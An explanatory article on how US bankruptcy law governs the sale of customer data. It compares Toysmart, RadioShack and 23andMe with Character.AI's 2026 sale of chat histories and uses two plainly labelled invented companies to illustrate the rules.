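# Selling customer data in bankruptcy: Character.AI's chats compared with RadioShack and 23andMe

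## How US bankruptcy law treats customer data

In November 2026, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected in a Delaware bankruptcy court to a sale planned by Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters. The company meant to sell its platform and the private chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The objection depends on how far a failed company may sell what its customers told it in order to pay its debts, a question US regulators faced as early as 2000.

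### Customer data as an asset

When a company files for bankruptcy, nearly everything it owns becomes part of a pool of property called the estate. Under Section 541(a) of the Bankruptcy Code, the estate includes intangible property as well as buildings and stock. A practice note by the law firm Blank Rome (2020) discusses social media accounts, domain names and telephone numbers as estate property. It also includes customers' personal information, which a bankrupt company cannot sell freely. This information lets a buyer reach people who have already paid for something similar, and it may be the best asset a closed online shop has left. Van Aalten (2015), in *Lessons from RadioShack*, calls it "a valuable intangible asset" that a company can turn into money for its creditors.

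In Chapter 11, a company keeps operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company, called the debtor, usually keeps its own managers, but they take on the duties of a trustee. This is why the Code refers to what "the trustee" may sell even when there is no outside trustee. The managers must run the estate for the benefit of creditors and get as much for the assets as they reasonably can. Lenders with collateral are paid first, then the costs of the case and some taxes and wages, then ordinary creditors, who often recover a small part of what they are owed. Most customers are not creditors, because the company owes them no money, so the managers' duty to raise money is not owed to most of the people whose data may be sold.

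A debtor can make everyday sales without court approval. To sell assets outside the ordinary course of business, such as a customer database, it must give notice and have a hearing under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. The debtor typically begins by signing a deal with a stalking horse bidder, whose offer sets the minimum price and terms for an auction. The stalking horse often gets a fee if it is outbid, as compensation for bidding first. The court approves the bidding rules and timetable, and the debtor notifies creditors and others with a stake. Rival bidders may then come forward, and the debtor picks a winner after the auction. The judge hears objections at a sale hearing and grants or refuses a sale order. The order can impose privacy conditions on the buyer that the sale contract lacks.

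Section 363(f), printed in GovInfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, allows a sale "free and clear" of other parties' interests in the property, such as a lender's lien, if at least one of five conditions holds. One condition is that the party with the interest consents. A buyer can therefore pay more than it would if old disputes came with the assets.

All this can happen quickly. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and the court approved the bidding procedures on 4 November, according to the company's notice to users, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December the company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million for the consumer platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale hearing was set for 7 and 8 December (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026). Regulators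 had eight weeks between the filing and the hearing to work out what data the company held and what it had promised about that data.

### Toysmart

Before 2005 the Bankruptcy Code had no special rule for personal information. A small case, that of Toysmart.com, exposed the gap. Toysmart, of Waltham, Massachusetts, sold educational toys online and was 60 percent owned by a Disney subsidiary, Buena Vista Internet Group. It collected customers' names, addresses, billing details and shopping preferences, as well as family profiles with children's names and birthdates. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* quotes Toysmart's privacy policy, which from September 1999 told customers that their information "will never be shared with a third party". In May 2000 Toysmart closed and immediately began soliciting bids for the whole company or for individual assets, including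 the customer list. Its creditors filed a bankruptcy petition against it on 9 June.

TRUSTe, a non-profit that certified privacy policies and had licensed its seal to Toysmart, alerted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. The FTC sued Toysmart on 10 July in a federal district court, outside the bankruptcy case. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC argued that a company that promises never to share data and then puts it up for sale has deceived the people who relied on the promise.

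Later that month the FTC and Toysmart announced a settlement that allowed a sale within narrow limits:

- Toysmart could sell the list only together with its entire website.
- The buyer had to be a "Qualified Buyer", meaning a company in a related market that agreed to take over Toysmart's obligations for the data.
- The buyer had to follow Toysmart's privacy statement. It could put the existing data to new uses only with opt-in consent, so that a customer who did not answer stayed under the old terms.
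- If the bankruptcy court approved neither such a sale nor a reorganisation plan within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the data.

Toysmart also had to immediately delete anything it had collected from children under 13 in violation of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a parent's consent. The FTC's complaint against Toysmart was its first under that law.

The commissioners approved the settlement 3–2. Orson Swindle voted against it because any sale to an outsider broke the promise: "'never' really means never." Sheila Anthony also dissented, objecting that the settlement inferred what customers wanted from the buyer's line of business, when Toysmart could have asked them. Mozelle Thompson voted in favour but urged any buyer to offer opt-out consent, under which data move unless the customer objects. Since Toysmart, people have continued to disagree about whether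 to remedy a broken privacy promise by finding a buyer who will behave as the old company did or by letting each customer decide.

More than 40 state attorneys general sided with Swindle (44 according to InternetNews' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case*, 42 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toysmart to Destroy Data, Be Paid*). They entered the case and argued that even a sale to another toy shop would violate the pledge. In August, Judge Carol Kenner declined to rule until an acceptable buyer appeared. The parties gave up on a sale in January 2001, and Buena Vista agreed to pay the creditors $50,000 for the destruction of the list, which covered about 250,000 customers. According to *FTC vs. Toysmart* (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001), Judge Kenner approved the plan but changed it so that the list never passed to Buena Vista. Toysmart's own lawyers would keep it and destroy it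 once creditors' claims were satisfied.

The Los Angeles Times reported that no other company came forward to buy the data, but InternetNews reported that Toysmart had disclosed an offer of more than $100,000 from an unnamed company. If InternetNews was right, the creditors accepted $50,000, less than half of that offer, because the FTC and the states were ready to sue over any sale. Either amount was small compared with the roughly $25 million the creditors claimed. The $50,000 came to 0.2% of their claims, or 20 cents per customer. Their lawyer, Christopher Panos, said that the list was going out of date and that a long court fight would bring in little more.

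Because everyone settled, no judge decided whether a promise never to share customer data binds a company in bankruptcy. Warren Agin, a Boston lawyer who chaired an American Bar Association subcommittee on the subject, doubted that existing law resolved the question. He asked whether a privacy pledge was a contract, and noted that Toysmart had routinely given customers' addresses to United Parcel Service to deliver the toys, which nobody would call a violation.

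### The 2005 rules

Congress took up the problem in 2001, when Senators Patrick Leahy and Orrin Hatch had an amendment added to a bankruptcy bill. The American Bankruptcy Institute traces this response to Toysmart and to Living.com, another failed company, which settled with the Texas attorney general. With some changes, the amendment became sections 231 and 232 of the Bankruptcy Abuse Prevention and Consumer Protection Act of 2005, *Public Law 109–8* (2005). The new rules let a debtor break a privacy promise if it follows a set procedure, which is closer to the FTC's settlement than to the states' position.

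The procedure covers only personally identifiable information (PII), as defined in section 101(41A) (GovInfo). The individual must have given the information to the debtor in connection with obtaining a product or service mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Six items count by themselves: a name, a home address, an email or other electronic address, a home telephone number, a Social Security number and a credit card number. A birth date or birthplace counts if it is linked to one of those six. Any other information about an identified person counts only if disclosing it "will result in contacting or identifying" that person. This definition fits a stored conversation less obviously than it fits a shop's mailing list.

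The special restriction in section 363(b)(1) applies only if the debtor, when offering a product or service, told individuals about a policy prohibiting the transfer of PII to outsiders (in the Code's words, persons "not affiliated with the debtor"), and only if that policy was in effect on the day the bankruptcy case began. A debtor with no policy, or with one that lets it share data with anyone, follows the ordinary rules for a section 363 sale. The test does not depend on how sensitive the data is, so a company that promised its customers a great deal faces more obstacles than one that promised nothing, even if the second holds far more intimate records.

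A company would risk an FTC case if it loosened its privacy policy the week before filing for bankruptcy so that the stricter version was no longer in effect on the filing date. The FTC treats applying a looser policy to data collected under a stricter one as a possible violation of section 5 of the FTC Act, and it brought such a case against Gateway Learning in 2004.

Once the restriction applies, the debtor can sell the data in two ways. It can show that the sale is consistent with the policy, for instance because the policy generally bans transfers but allows them in a sale of the business. Otherwise, it needs the court's approval after a consumer privacy ombudsman has reviewed the sale. The judge must give "due consideration to the facts, circumstances, and conditions" of the sale, and must find that "no showing was made" that it would violate applicable law outside the Bankruptcy Code.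 Under that wording, someone other than the debtor has to show that the sale is unlawful, and if nobody tries, the judge can make the finding without any evidence that it is lawful.

### The ombudsman

Under section 332, the court orders the U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, to appoint one disinterested person as ombudsman. The appointment must come at least seven days before the hearing, according to the current text in FindLaw's *Consumer privacy ombudsman*; the 2005 Act required only five. The ombudsman may appear at the hearing and gives the judge information about the proposed sale. This information may include the debtor's privacy policy, the privacy customers would lose or gain, the sale's costs or benefits to them, and alternatives that would reduce the harm. The ombudsman may not disclose any PII seen while doing this work.

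The judge does not have to follow the ombudsman's advice, though judges often do. Much of that advice follows the Toysmart conditions from 2000, which *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019) describes as still the template for sales that break a privacy policy. A Harvard Law Review note, *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*, finds that many ombudsman reports consist of quoted policies, summaries of privacy statutes and passages copied from earlier reports. For example, the ombudsman in the General Motors bankruptcy reused parts of a report written about a month earlier for Chrysler. The note contrasts these reports with the one for Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender that filed for bankruptcy in 2022 with financial data on about 600,000 customers. Celsius argued that its sale would comply with its privacy policy and that it needed no ombudsman. The judge chose to appoint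 one anyway, and the resulting 86-page report proposed leaving certain inactive accounts out of the sale.

The same note explains why debtors resist having an ombudsman. The estate pays the ombudsman, which leaves less for creditors. The fee seems to be the weaker objection, since the median across cases from 2005 to mid-2020 was under $14,000, although the Celsius ombudsman charged about $127,000. Conditions on the sale can cost far more. When the bankrupt bookseller Borders proposed to sell its customer data to Barnes & Noble, the ombudsman suggested requiring opt-in consent for some of it. Barnes & Noble replied that this "would destroy the value of the transaction", because most customers would never answer the request. It was probably right about the customers, and privacy advocates distrust opt-out for the same reason, since most customers' data would be sold only because they didn't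 respond.

### Two invented companies

Suppose two companies, each with 400,000 customers, file for Chapter 11 on the same day. Fernhill sells pet food by subscription and promises in its privacy policy never to give customer information to anyone outside the company. Larkspur rents out musical instruments and makes the same promise, but its policy allows a transfer to a company that buys the business.

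Fernhill finds a rival pet food firm willing to buy everything. The restriction applies because Fernhill's policy was in force at filing and bans transfers to outsiders. Selling to the rival would break that policy, so the U.S. Trustee must appoint an ombudsman, who recommends that the buyer adopt Fernhill's policy, that customers get 30 days to opt out, and that Fernhill delete accounts with no orders in three years. The judge can approve the sale on those terms if nobody shows that it would break some other law. But if a state attorney general shows that breaking the promise would be a deceptive practice under that state's statute, the judge cannot make the required finding. Fernhill must then either leave out the customer list or change the deal, perhaps by transferring only the data of customers who opt in.

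Larkspur sells its whole business to an instrument dealer. The policy allows this, so the judge can approve the transfer without an ombudsman, though the judge may still appoint one, as in Celsius. If no dealer wants the business and Larkspur tries to sell only the customer list to an advertising firm, the exception does not apply because the firm is not buying the business, and Larkspur is in the same position as Fernhill.

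The two companies differ by a single clause in their privacy policies, which few customers read, and any company can have a lawyer add such a clause.

### What attorneys general can do

Customers rarely appear in these cases because a lawyer costs more than each of them stands to lose. Attorneys general can appear for them. Section 1109(b) of the Bankruptcy Code gives any "party in interest" in a Chapter 11 case the right to be heard on any issue. A state may qualify as a creditor, for example if it is owed penalties, or argue that its duty to enforce its own statutes gives it an interest. Rule 2018(b) of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure also allows an attorney general to speak for consumer creditors if the court finds this to be in the public interest, but one who appears only under this rule cannot appeal. A state can also act outside the bankruptcy court. Filing for bankruptcy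 halts most lawsuits against the debtor, but section 362(b)(4) exempts governments that are enforcing their regulatory powers, although they generally cannot collect money judgments that way.

Section 363(b)(1) leaves it to others to show that a sale would be illegal. A state's strongest option within the bankruptcy case is to do this by citing a consumer protection or privacy statute that the sale would violate. This assumes that state privacy law still binds a company in bankruptcy, a question that came before a court in 23andMe's 2025 case. A state can also ask for less than a ban, such as an ombudsman, a delay, opt-in consent, deletion of some records, or limits on how the buyer may use the rest.

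*Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes several of the usual filings in the Character.AI case. The states filed a notice of interest and reservation of rights on 14 October, two days after the company filed for bankruptcy. They objected to the bidding procedures on 23 October and to the sale itself on 20 November, asking the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the AI models trained on them.

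States have good reason to move that early because, under section 363(m), a reversal on appeal does not undo a sale to a good-faith buyer unless a court has put the sale on hold with a stay. An attorney general who loses at the sale hearing therefore has to win a stay before the deal closes to prevent such a buyer from keeping the data.

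## RadioShack in 2015

State attorneys general used several of these powers against RadioShack, an electronics chain that had promised customers never to sell their information. The company, based in Fort Worth, Texas, had not made a profit since 2011. It filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 5 February 2015, planning to sell up to 2,400 stores to General Wireless, an affiliate of the hedge fund Standard General, as Wahba reported in *RadioShack pulls the plug and files for bankruptcy* (2015).

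Judge Brendan Shannon, who now has the Character.AI case, also presided over RadioShack's. His initials are in the case number, 15-10197 (BLS), on RadioShack's *Notice of Agreement Regarding Sale of Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2015), which contains the eventual settlement. A May 2015 FTC letter gives his full name.

### Two attempts to sell the data

RadioShack first included its customer data in the sale of its stores. Texas objected on 20 March, and CIO's *About 25 US states oppose sale of RadioShack's customer data* reported that 21 other consumer protection agencies backed Texas within days. Standard General then dropped the data and the intellectual property from its offer. Judge Shannon approved the sale of about 1,740 stores at the end of March, on a bid worth about $160 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bankruptcy judge approves RadioShack asset sale*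 (2015).

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton welcomed the change and urged RadioShack to rule out any future sale of the data. On 10 April, less than two weeks later, RadioShack asked the court to let it auction its brand, other intellectual property and customer data. The U.S. Trustee objected that the company had not made clear which data it meant to sell, as Field reported in *Trustee Wants RadioShack's Customer Data Out Of Sale* (2015).

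*You Are Selling My What?* (Van Aalten, Victor and Whinery, 2015) reports that the coalition had grown to 38 members by May, including the District of Columbia. Press reports give lower numbers, mostly because they appeared while states were still joining. The settlement names only 17 states as parties. One of them, Hawaii, took part through its consumer protection office rather than its attorney general.

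### How many records

RadioShack's databases held about 117 million customer records in more than 170 categories of data, according to the settlement filing. The number of people was probably lower, because some records belonged to businesses and RadioShack said many might be duplicates or out of date.

The company offered for sale the part it considered most relevant:

- About 67 million complete names and mailing addresses, of which about 8.3 million came with an email address.
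- About 200,000 email addresses with no mailing address, which brings the total to the 8.5 million that Texas cited.
- Telephone numbers.
- 21 fields of transaction data, such as the product, the price and the store.

Other sources give different figures. In March, Hilco Streambank, a firm that markets the assets of bankrupt companies, advertised 13 million email addresses and 65 million names. Van Aalten and colleagues give 117 fields of data, while the settlement has more than 170 categories; they may have counted only the transaction database. RadioShack chose the smaller set of 67 million names before the settlement talks began, but Brown (2015), in *U.S. judge rules RadioShack IP auction was fair*, described it as a reduction from the 117 million first sought, which makes the cut look like a result of the settlement.

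Much of the data was old. The privacy ombudsman counted only about 11.9 million mailing addresses of customers who had bought something in the previous 12 months. RadioShack told the FTC that it normally kept purchase histories for three years, or indefinitely for customers with a warranty or service plan. For the previous five years, however, it had kept all of them because of litigation holds, which require a company to preserve possible evidence for lawsuits.

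### The promises

RadioShack told customers on its website that it would not "sell or rent your personally identifiable information to anyone at any time." That sentence had been there since at least April 2004. Signs in its stores read, "We pride ourselves on not selling our private mailing list."

Section 363(b)(1) applied to these promises because both were still in force on the day RadioShack filed for bankruptcy, and neither made an exception for a sale of the business. RadioShack was therefore in the same position as Fernhill, the invented pet food company. On 4 March Shannon ordered the U.S. Trustee to appoint an ombudsman, and eight days later the Trustee chose Elise Frejka, a New York lawyer.

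The states argued that selling the data after promising not to would be a deceptive practice under their consumer protection statutes, so Judge Shannon could not approve the sale. Texas told the court that every version of the privacy policy contained an "unequivocal provision" against selling personally identifiable information. The website's policy did, but it covered only information that RadioShack collected online. The signs in its stores referred to a mailing list, and a lawyer for RadioShack could have argued that this did not include a record of what each person bought.

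### AT&T and Apple

Two of RadioShack's suppliers argued that some of the data was not RadioShack's to sell. One was AT&T, for which RadioShack had sold phones and service under an agreement dating from 2005. In March AT&T's lawyers told the court that the company's protected information must not be "provided or sold to third parties," as Consumerist reported in *AT&T Asked RadioShack To Destroy Customer And Proprietary Information* (2015). Their April settlement barred RadioShack and its successors from passing on AT&T customer data. AT&T objected again in May because the new auction seemed to include the same data. According to JD Supra, AT&T feared liability under federal telecommunications law and opposed any terms that would release the buyer from responsibility for misuse.

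Apple argued that, under their reseller agreement, RadioShack had given up any legal interest in information about people who bought Apple products (Sheahan and Patterson, *FTC, State Regulators, and Apple Weigh in on RadioShack Customer Data Sale*, 2015). Section 363 allows a debtor to sell only what belongs to the estate. If Apple was right, no ombudsman or promise by the buyer could have made the sale of that data lawful. Customers had no comparable contract with RadioShack, only a privacy policy, and since Toysmart it had been unclear whether a privacy policy counts as a contract.

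In early May, General Wireless also claimed that it already owned the customer data collected while it was taking over the stores and that this data should not be in the auction, according to Chiappardi (2015), in *RadioShack Buyer Wants Its Customer Data Out Of IP Sale*.

Accounts differ on how the suppliers' objections ended. Zeman's *RadioShack Finalizes Sale of Name and Customer Data* lists the AT&T and Apple data among the issues resolved in the week before approval. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *RadioShack Bankruptcy Court Approves Sale of Personal Information Collected by Debtor* (2015) reports that the court approved the sale over both companies' objections.

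### The FTC's letter and the ombudsman's report

Jessica Rich, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to Frejka on 16 May, giving the bureau's view and not that of the commissioners. She warned that selling the data would break RadioShack's promise and could be a deceptive or unfair practice under section 5 of the FTC Act, but accepted that a bankrupt company has an interest in raising money for its creditors. She wrote that the bureau's concerns "would be greatly diminished" if the sale followed the Toysmart model. Under that model, RadioShack would sell the data only with other assets, and only to a buyer in substantially the same lines of business. The buyer would follow RadioShack's privacy policies and get opt-in consent for any material change that affected the data.

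Alternatively, RadioShack could ask customers for consent before the transfer and delete the data of anyone who did not consent. The FTC never asked the court to forbid a sale, although some reports counted it among the objectors.

There was some doubt about whether the buyer met the line-of-business condition, because Standard General is a hedge fund and had never been an electronics retailer. Frejka assessed General Wireless instead and found that it qualified, because it was already running the stores and had agreed to keep them and the website going.

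Frejka filed her report the same day. She concluded that section 5 "would likely prohibit" RadioShack from transferring the data, because a transfer would break its promises, and that state consumer protection laws required much the same analysis. She still supported the sale on the terms the parties had just negotiated, and judged that customers did not need to opt in. She wrote that the data was "not of a sensitive nature," that most of it was available from public sources, and that the sale included no card numbers. She also found no evidence that RadioShack had collected information from children under 13.

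She also thought that asking for consent by post was too expensive and unlikely to get many answers. At 30 cents a letter, writing to 67 million addresses would have cost about $20 million, most of what General Wireless was paying for the entire package. But this reasoning does not apply to customers with email addresses, whom General Wireless had to email anyway. Asking them to opt in would have cost no more than letting them opt out, though General Wireless would have lost most of the names on the list.

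A column in the Los Angeles Times, *The RadioShack bankruptcy shows you can’t trust a company’s privacy pledge* (2015), criticized Frejka's casual view of the data. It argued that people whose addresses are public may still not want merchants to trade them, and that a list of 67 million likely electronics buyers would be expensive to compile. The second point is a good one, because General Wireless would have had little reason to buy the data if it had been as freely available as Frejka suggested. A leaked record of a battery purchase would do most people little harm, and the column did not claim otherwise. It objected that RadioShack had made an unconditional promise and that the FTC and the ombudsman were helping the company get out of it.

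### The settlement

RadioShack, General Wireless and the states began mediation on 14 May, with a retired Texas bankruptcy judge as mediator. Frejka, the expert who advised Shannon on the deal, also took part, though she was not a party to the agreement. The parties agreed to narrow the sale as follows.

| Data | What RadioShack offered | What General Wireless could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Names and mailing addresses | About 67 million | The same, less opt-outs and undeliverable emails |
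| Email addresses | About 8.5 million | Only those active in the two years before the filing |
| Telephone numbers | Included | None |
| Transaction data | 21 fields | 7 fields, from the five years before the filing |
| Credit and debit card numbers | None | None |
| Social Security numbers | None | None |

Paxton's announcement of the settlement presented the last two rows as protections, but RadioShack gave up nothing by agreeing to them. It had never offered card numbers for sale, and it had not kept the Social Security numbers it collected when signing up customers for wireless service.

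The cut from 21 transaction fields to seven probably removed little personal information. General Wireless could still buy the store number, date and time, product code, product description, price, method of payment and amount paid. These show what a person bought, where, when and how they paid for it. They would also show who had bought an iPhone, unless RadioShack removed Apple sales first. The 14 deleted fields included the store's name, address and phone number, which anyone can look up from the store number. They also included the register number, the employees' initials, the sales tax and the legal text on the receipt. Only one deleted field, the answers to questions asked about certain products, seems likely to have held anything personal that the other fields did not. Customers gained more from the removal of telephone numbers and the limits on how old the emails and purchases could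 be.

Before RadioShack handed over a customer's data, and no later than 60 days after the sale closed, General Wireless had to email that customer if it had a usable address. The email had to say clearly that General Wireless had bought RadioShack's operating assets and give the customer seven days to opt out. If the customer opted out or the email bounced, RadioShack would destroy the data instead of transferring it.

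About 58.7 million of the 67 million names offered had no email address attached, and these customers got much less protection. General Wireless could take their data without telling them. The agreement put it "under no obligation" to send them a postal mailing, though any mailing it chose to send within two years of closing had to include a notice and a toll-free number for opting out. The parties also agreed that no public notice was necessary. General Wireless had to offer an opt-out on RadioShack's website and by telephone, but this would help only people who had learned of the sale some other way.

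Opting out also had a different effect for these customers. If a customer received the letter and opted out, the agreement promises only that RadioShack's old privacy policy would continue to apply. It does not say that General Wireless had to delete the record, although the company did have to destroy a customer's record if the letter came back undeliverable.

General Wireless agreed to follow RadioShack's privacy policy for the data it bought, and acknowledged that the policy barred it from selling or transferring the data again. It could materially change the policy only for customers who opted in. According to the Texas Attorney General, General Wireless also agreed not to share the data with Sprint, the wireless carrier, which was about to open its own counters in most of the stores. This may have been the most useful term for customers, since Sprint had an obvious use for a list of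 phone buyers.

Paxton announced that RadioShack would destroy "the overwhelming bulk" of its consumer data. That is a fair description of the data categories, since only about ten of more than 170 could pass to the buyer, General Wireless. But the buyer could receive up to 67 million of the 117 million customer records, or 57%, so the description is wrong if applied to customers. RadioShack could also delay destroying any data under a litigation hold until the hold ended. It had to file a first certificate of compliance with the court, but later certificates of destruction went only to Frejka.

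The parties could settle this way because RadioShack kept its customer data in a table, with a separate column for each kind of fact. The lawyers could delete the columns the buyer didn't need and still leave the buyer a working customer list.

### The price, and a higher offer

The auction opened on 11 May at $12 million. Bidding had reached $18 million when RadioShack switched to sealed final bids, and General Wireless won with $26.2 million. According to Twice, which puts the final price at $26.6 million, the purchase included the customer database, the RadioShack brand in the United States, patents, domain names, a global sourcing operation and the network of franchised dealers. Because these assets were sold together, neither figure shows what the data was worth by itself.

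A losing bidder, Wonderland Investment Group of China, then offered $30 million. The unsecured creditors' committee and Salus Capital Partners, a lender with a priority claim on the intellectual property, asked Shannon to reopen the auction. He refused on 20 May, mainly because the auction rules allowed the switch to sealed bids. The Associated Press (2015) reported that he also noted concerns about upsetting the privacy settlement. A lawyer for Texas had told him that the states would not support a sale to anyone except General Wireless.

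The settlement therefore helped General Wireless keep its purchase despite a rival offer that was $3.8 million higher. This gives bidders a reason to settle with the attorneys general early, since a later, higher bidder will have no such agreement. Creditors, who were not part of the mediation, may bear the cost of protecting customers.

### What the court did not decide

Shannon signed the sale order on 4 June, finding that "no showing was made" that the sale, on the agreed terms, would violate other law, according to InfoLawGroup's *RadioShack Bankruptcy Case Highlights Value of Consumer Data* (2015). The states had come to court to argue that the sale was illegal, but in the settlement they agreed to withdraw their objections and support the deal in every forum. Shannon therefore did not have to decide whether a company violates Texas law by selling data it promised not to sell, or whether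 a buyer's promise to follow the old policy cures the violation.

Mindful of what later courts could read into the order, the parties agreed that it would cite the standard in section 363(b)(1) and would not mention Toysmart, even though Frejka's report relied on Toysmart throughout. The states had opposed the FTC's Toysmart settlement in 2000, which may be why they did not want a judge to endorse it.

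New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, said the agreement could serve as a model for future bankruptcies, according to CIO's *RadioShack, US states reach agreement on sale of customer data*. It is a reasonable model for selling a mailing list. The states got limits on resale and on old data from a company that had few other ways to close the deal. In return, they let RadioShack break its promise not to sell customer data and accepted that most of the people affected would never hear about the sale.

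Van Aalten and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, concluded from the case that companies should remove promises never to sell data from their privacy policies, or add an exception for bankruptcy. They noted that the data in RadioShack and earlier large cases had not been sensitive, and predicted stronger resistance to sales of sensitive data.

### The second bankruptcy

General Wireless itself filed for Chapter 11 on 8 March 2017. According to Cole Schotz's *New Delaware Chapter 11 Filing*, it blamed its partnership with Sprint for leaving it short of capital, although the core shops had become profitable again. Kensington, a Boston-area family office that had lent General Wireless $23 million, offered $15 million for the brand. No better offer arrived, and Kensington agreed to take the brand and license it back to General Wireless, according to Fox Business's *RadioShack brand to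 survive under new owner*.

It is unclear what happened to the customer records. The sale notice, Hilco Streambank's *Controlling Interest in Intellectual Property of RadioShack to be Sold* (2017), describes the brands but does not mention customer data. However, Kensington was bidding for a subsidiary that owned the brand, not the brand itself, and the 2015 settlement had allowed General Wireless to place the customer data in a wholly owned subsidiary. If General Wireless had put the data in the same subsidiary as the brand, Kensington would have gained control of the data without any record changing owner, and General Wireless could have argued that it had kept its promise not to sell or transfer the data.

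## 23andMe in 2025: the auction and the buyer's promises

A decade after the RadioShack sale, the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for Chapter 11 in St. Louis and put its customers' DNA data up for auction. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected. Van Aalten and colleagues had predicted this stronger resistance to sales of sensitive data. Most of the objectors dropped their objections in June 2025, after a non-profit run by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, won the bidding and promised to change little.

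### What was for sale

Customers of 23andMe sent in a saliva sample and got back reports on their ancestry and their risk of certain diseases. In *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025), state attorneys general listed what the company kept:

- Saliva samples. About 10.4 million customers had agreed to let 23andMe store theirs.
- Genetic results, including a file of each customer's raw genetic code.
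- Health information from surveys and from medical records that customers had uploaded.
- Family trees, in which customers entered details of relatives who may never have used 23andMe.
- Names, birth dates, sex, gender and contact details.

More than 80% of customers had enrolled in medical research, for which 23andMe removed their names from the data. The purchase agreement counted customers by the consents they had given and the health surveys they had completed, probably because DNA is more useful to a drug researcher with a medical history attached.

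The states emphasised that nobody can replace a stolen genome, and that it reveals information about the customer's relatives, including children not yet born. Deleting columns of data, as in the RadioShack settlement, was hardly an option at 23andMe because bidders wanted the most sensitive data. Removing names might not have helped much either, since genetic data can never be "truly deidentified", according to the California Attorney General's complaint in *People v. Chrome Holding Co. et al*, filed against the former 23andMe under its new name.

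### The breach and the filing

In October 2023, 23andMe confirmed a breach that affected almost 7 million customers, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025). The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that New York's attorney general said the company first denied the breach and then blamed customers for how they used their passwords. Her office found that 23andMe had no protection against attackers with stolen login details and had not fixed weaknesses it knew about.

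23andMe filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025. It blamed inflation, competition and the breach, but Judge Brian Walsh thought legal claims over the breach were perhaps the biggest strain on its finances. He wrote this in the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, which approved the sale.

Because of the breach, the main creditors were current and former customers. Apart from some insurance, the sale of the company was their only obvious source of compensation. In the Toysmart and RadioShack cases, conditions that protected customers cost other people money. At 23andMe, a condition that protected a customer's DNA but lowered the sale price could have reduced the same customer's compensation for the breach.

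### Two rounds of bidding

The auction began on 14 May with seven bidders and an opening bid of $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won after three days with a bid of $256 million. The backup bidder, at $146 million, was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that Wojcicki had set up soon after the bankruptcy filing. She and her affiliates provided all its money. As chief executive of 23andMe, she had tried to take the company private in 2024.

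TTAM then raised its offer to $305 million, more than double its bid at the auction. Walsh allowed a final round after TTAM and Regeneron agreed on its rules during a break in a hearing, whereas Judge Shannon had refused to reopen RadioShack's auction for a late bidder. Regeneron did not bid again, and TTAM won on 13 June.

Wojcicki was still a director of 23andMe, so the company was selling to an insider. According to the court's sale order, *Order (I) Approving (A) the Debtors' Entry into the Sale Transaction Documents* (2025), a committee of independent directors ran the sale, and she took no part in the committee's decisions. The price was also $49 million higher than Regeneron's, which is evidence against favoritism.

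TTAM paid about $23 per customer for the roughly 13 million who remained, while RadioShack's buyer had paid about 39 cents per name on the retailer's list. The comparison is rough because both buyers also got a brand and other assets, and TTAM got a working business with its laboratory data and research programme. Bloomberg Law reported in *Bankrupt 23andMe's DNA Data Gets Sale Nod as Concerns Linger* that 23andMe's lawyers and bankers declined to comment on what the customer data was worth.

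### The customers who left

23andMe had more than 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy. By the sale hearing in June, about 1.9 million of them, or one in eight, had deleted their accounts.

23andMe published a notice of the sale in the Wall Street Journal on 2 April but did not begin sending notices to customers until 11 June. On 10 June, before those notices went out, its interim chief executive, Joe Selsavage, told Congress that nearly 2 million people had already asked it to delete their data, according to The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data*.

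Some of those who stayed may also have wanted to leave. Customers complained to the ombudsman that they had struggled to delete their own accounts or those of relatives who had died. RadioShack customers lost nothing by opting out of its list, but 23andMe customers who deleted their accounts lost the reports they had paid for unless they downloaded them first. Guerrini and McGuire (2025) explained in *The 23andMe Bankruptcy* that the company could not restore a deleted account or remove the data from research already under way, and they considered it reasonable for customers to wait until they knew who the buyer was.

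### How the ombudsman was appointed

The company at first asked Walsh to rule that it didn't need a consumer privacy ombudsman because its privacy policy, like that of Larkspur, the fictional company that rents instruments, allowed it to transfer customer data in a sale of the business. Walsh later wrote that the Bankruptcy Code may not have required an ombudsman.

In a letter about the sale, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson pointed out that 23andMe had promised customers that its privacy statement would still apply to their data after a transfer in bankruptcy. The company welcomed the letter and said any buyer would have to accept its policies, but a lawyer for the U.S. Trustee still wanted a privacy ombudsman, as Privacy Daily reported in *DOJ Backs 23andMe Privacy Ombudsman in Response to FTC* (2025).

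On 7 April, 23andMe offered, as a compromise, to hire a "customer data representative" to oversee how it handled the data. Texas and the U.S. Trustee filed competing motions the same week, and the three disagreed about who should oversee the data and with what powers, according to JD Supra. A week later, 27 states and the District of Columbia asked for both an ombudsman and a security examiner (Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt 23andMe Needs Security Examiner for Data, 27 States Say* (2025)). They had reason to prefer an ombudsman to a representative hired by 23andMe, because the U.S. Trustee would choose the ombudsman.

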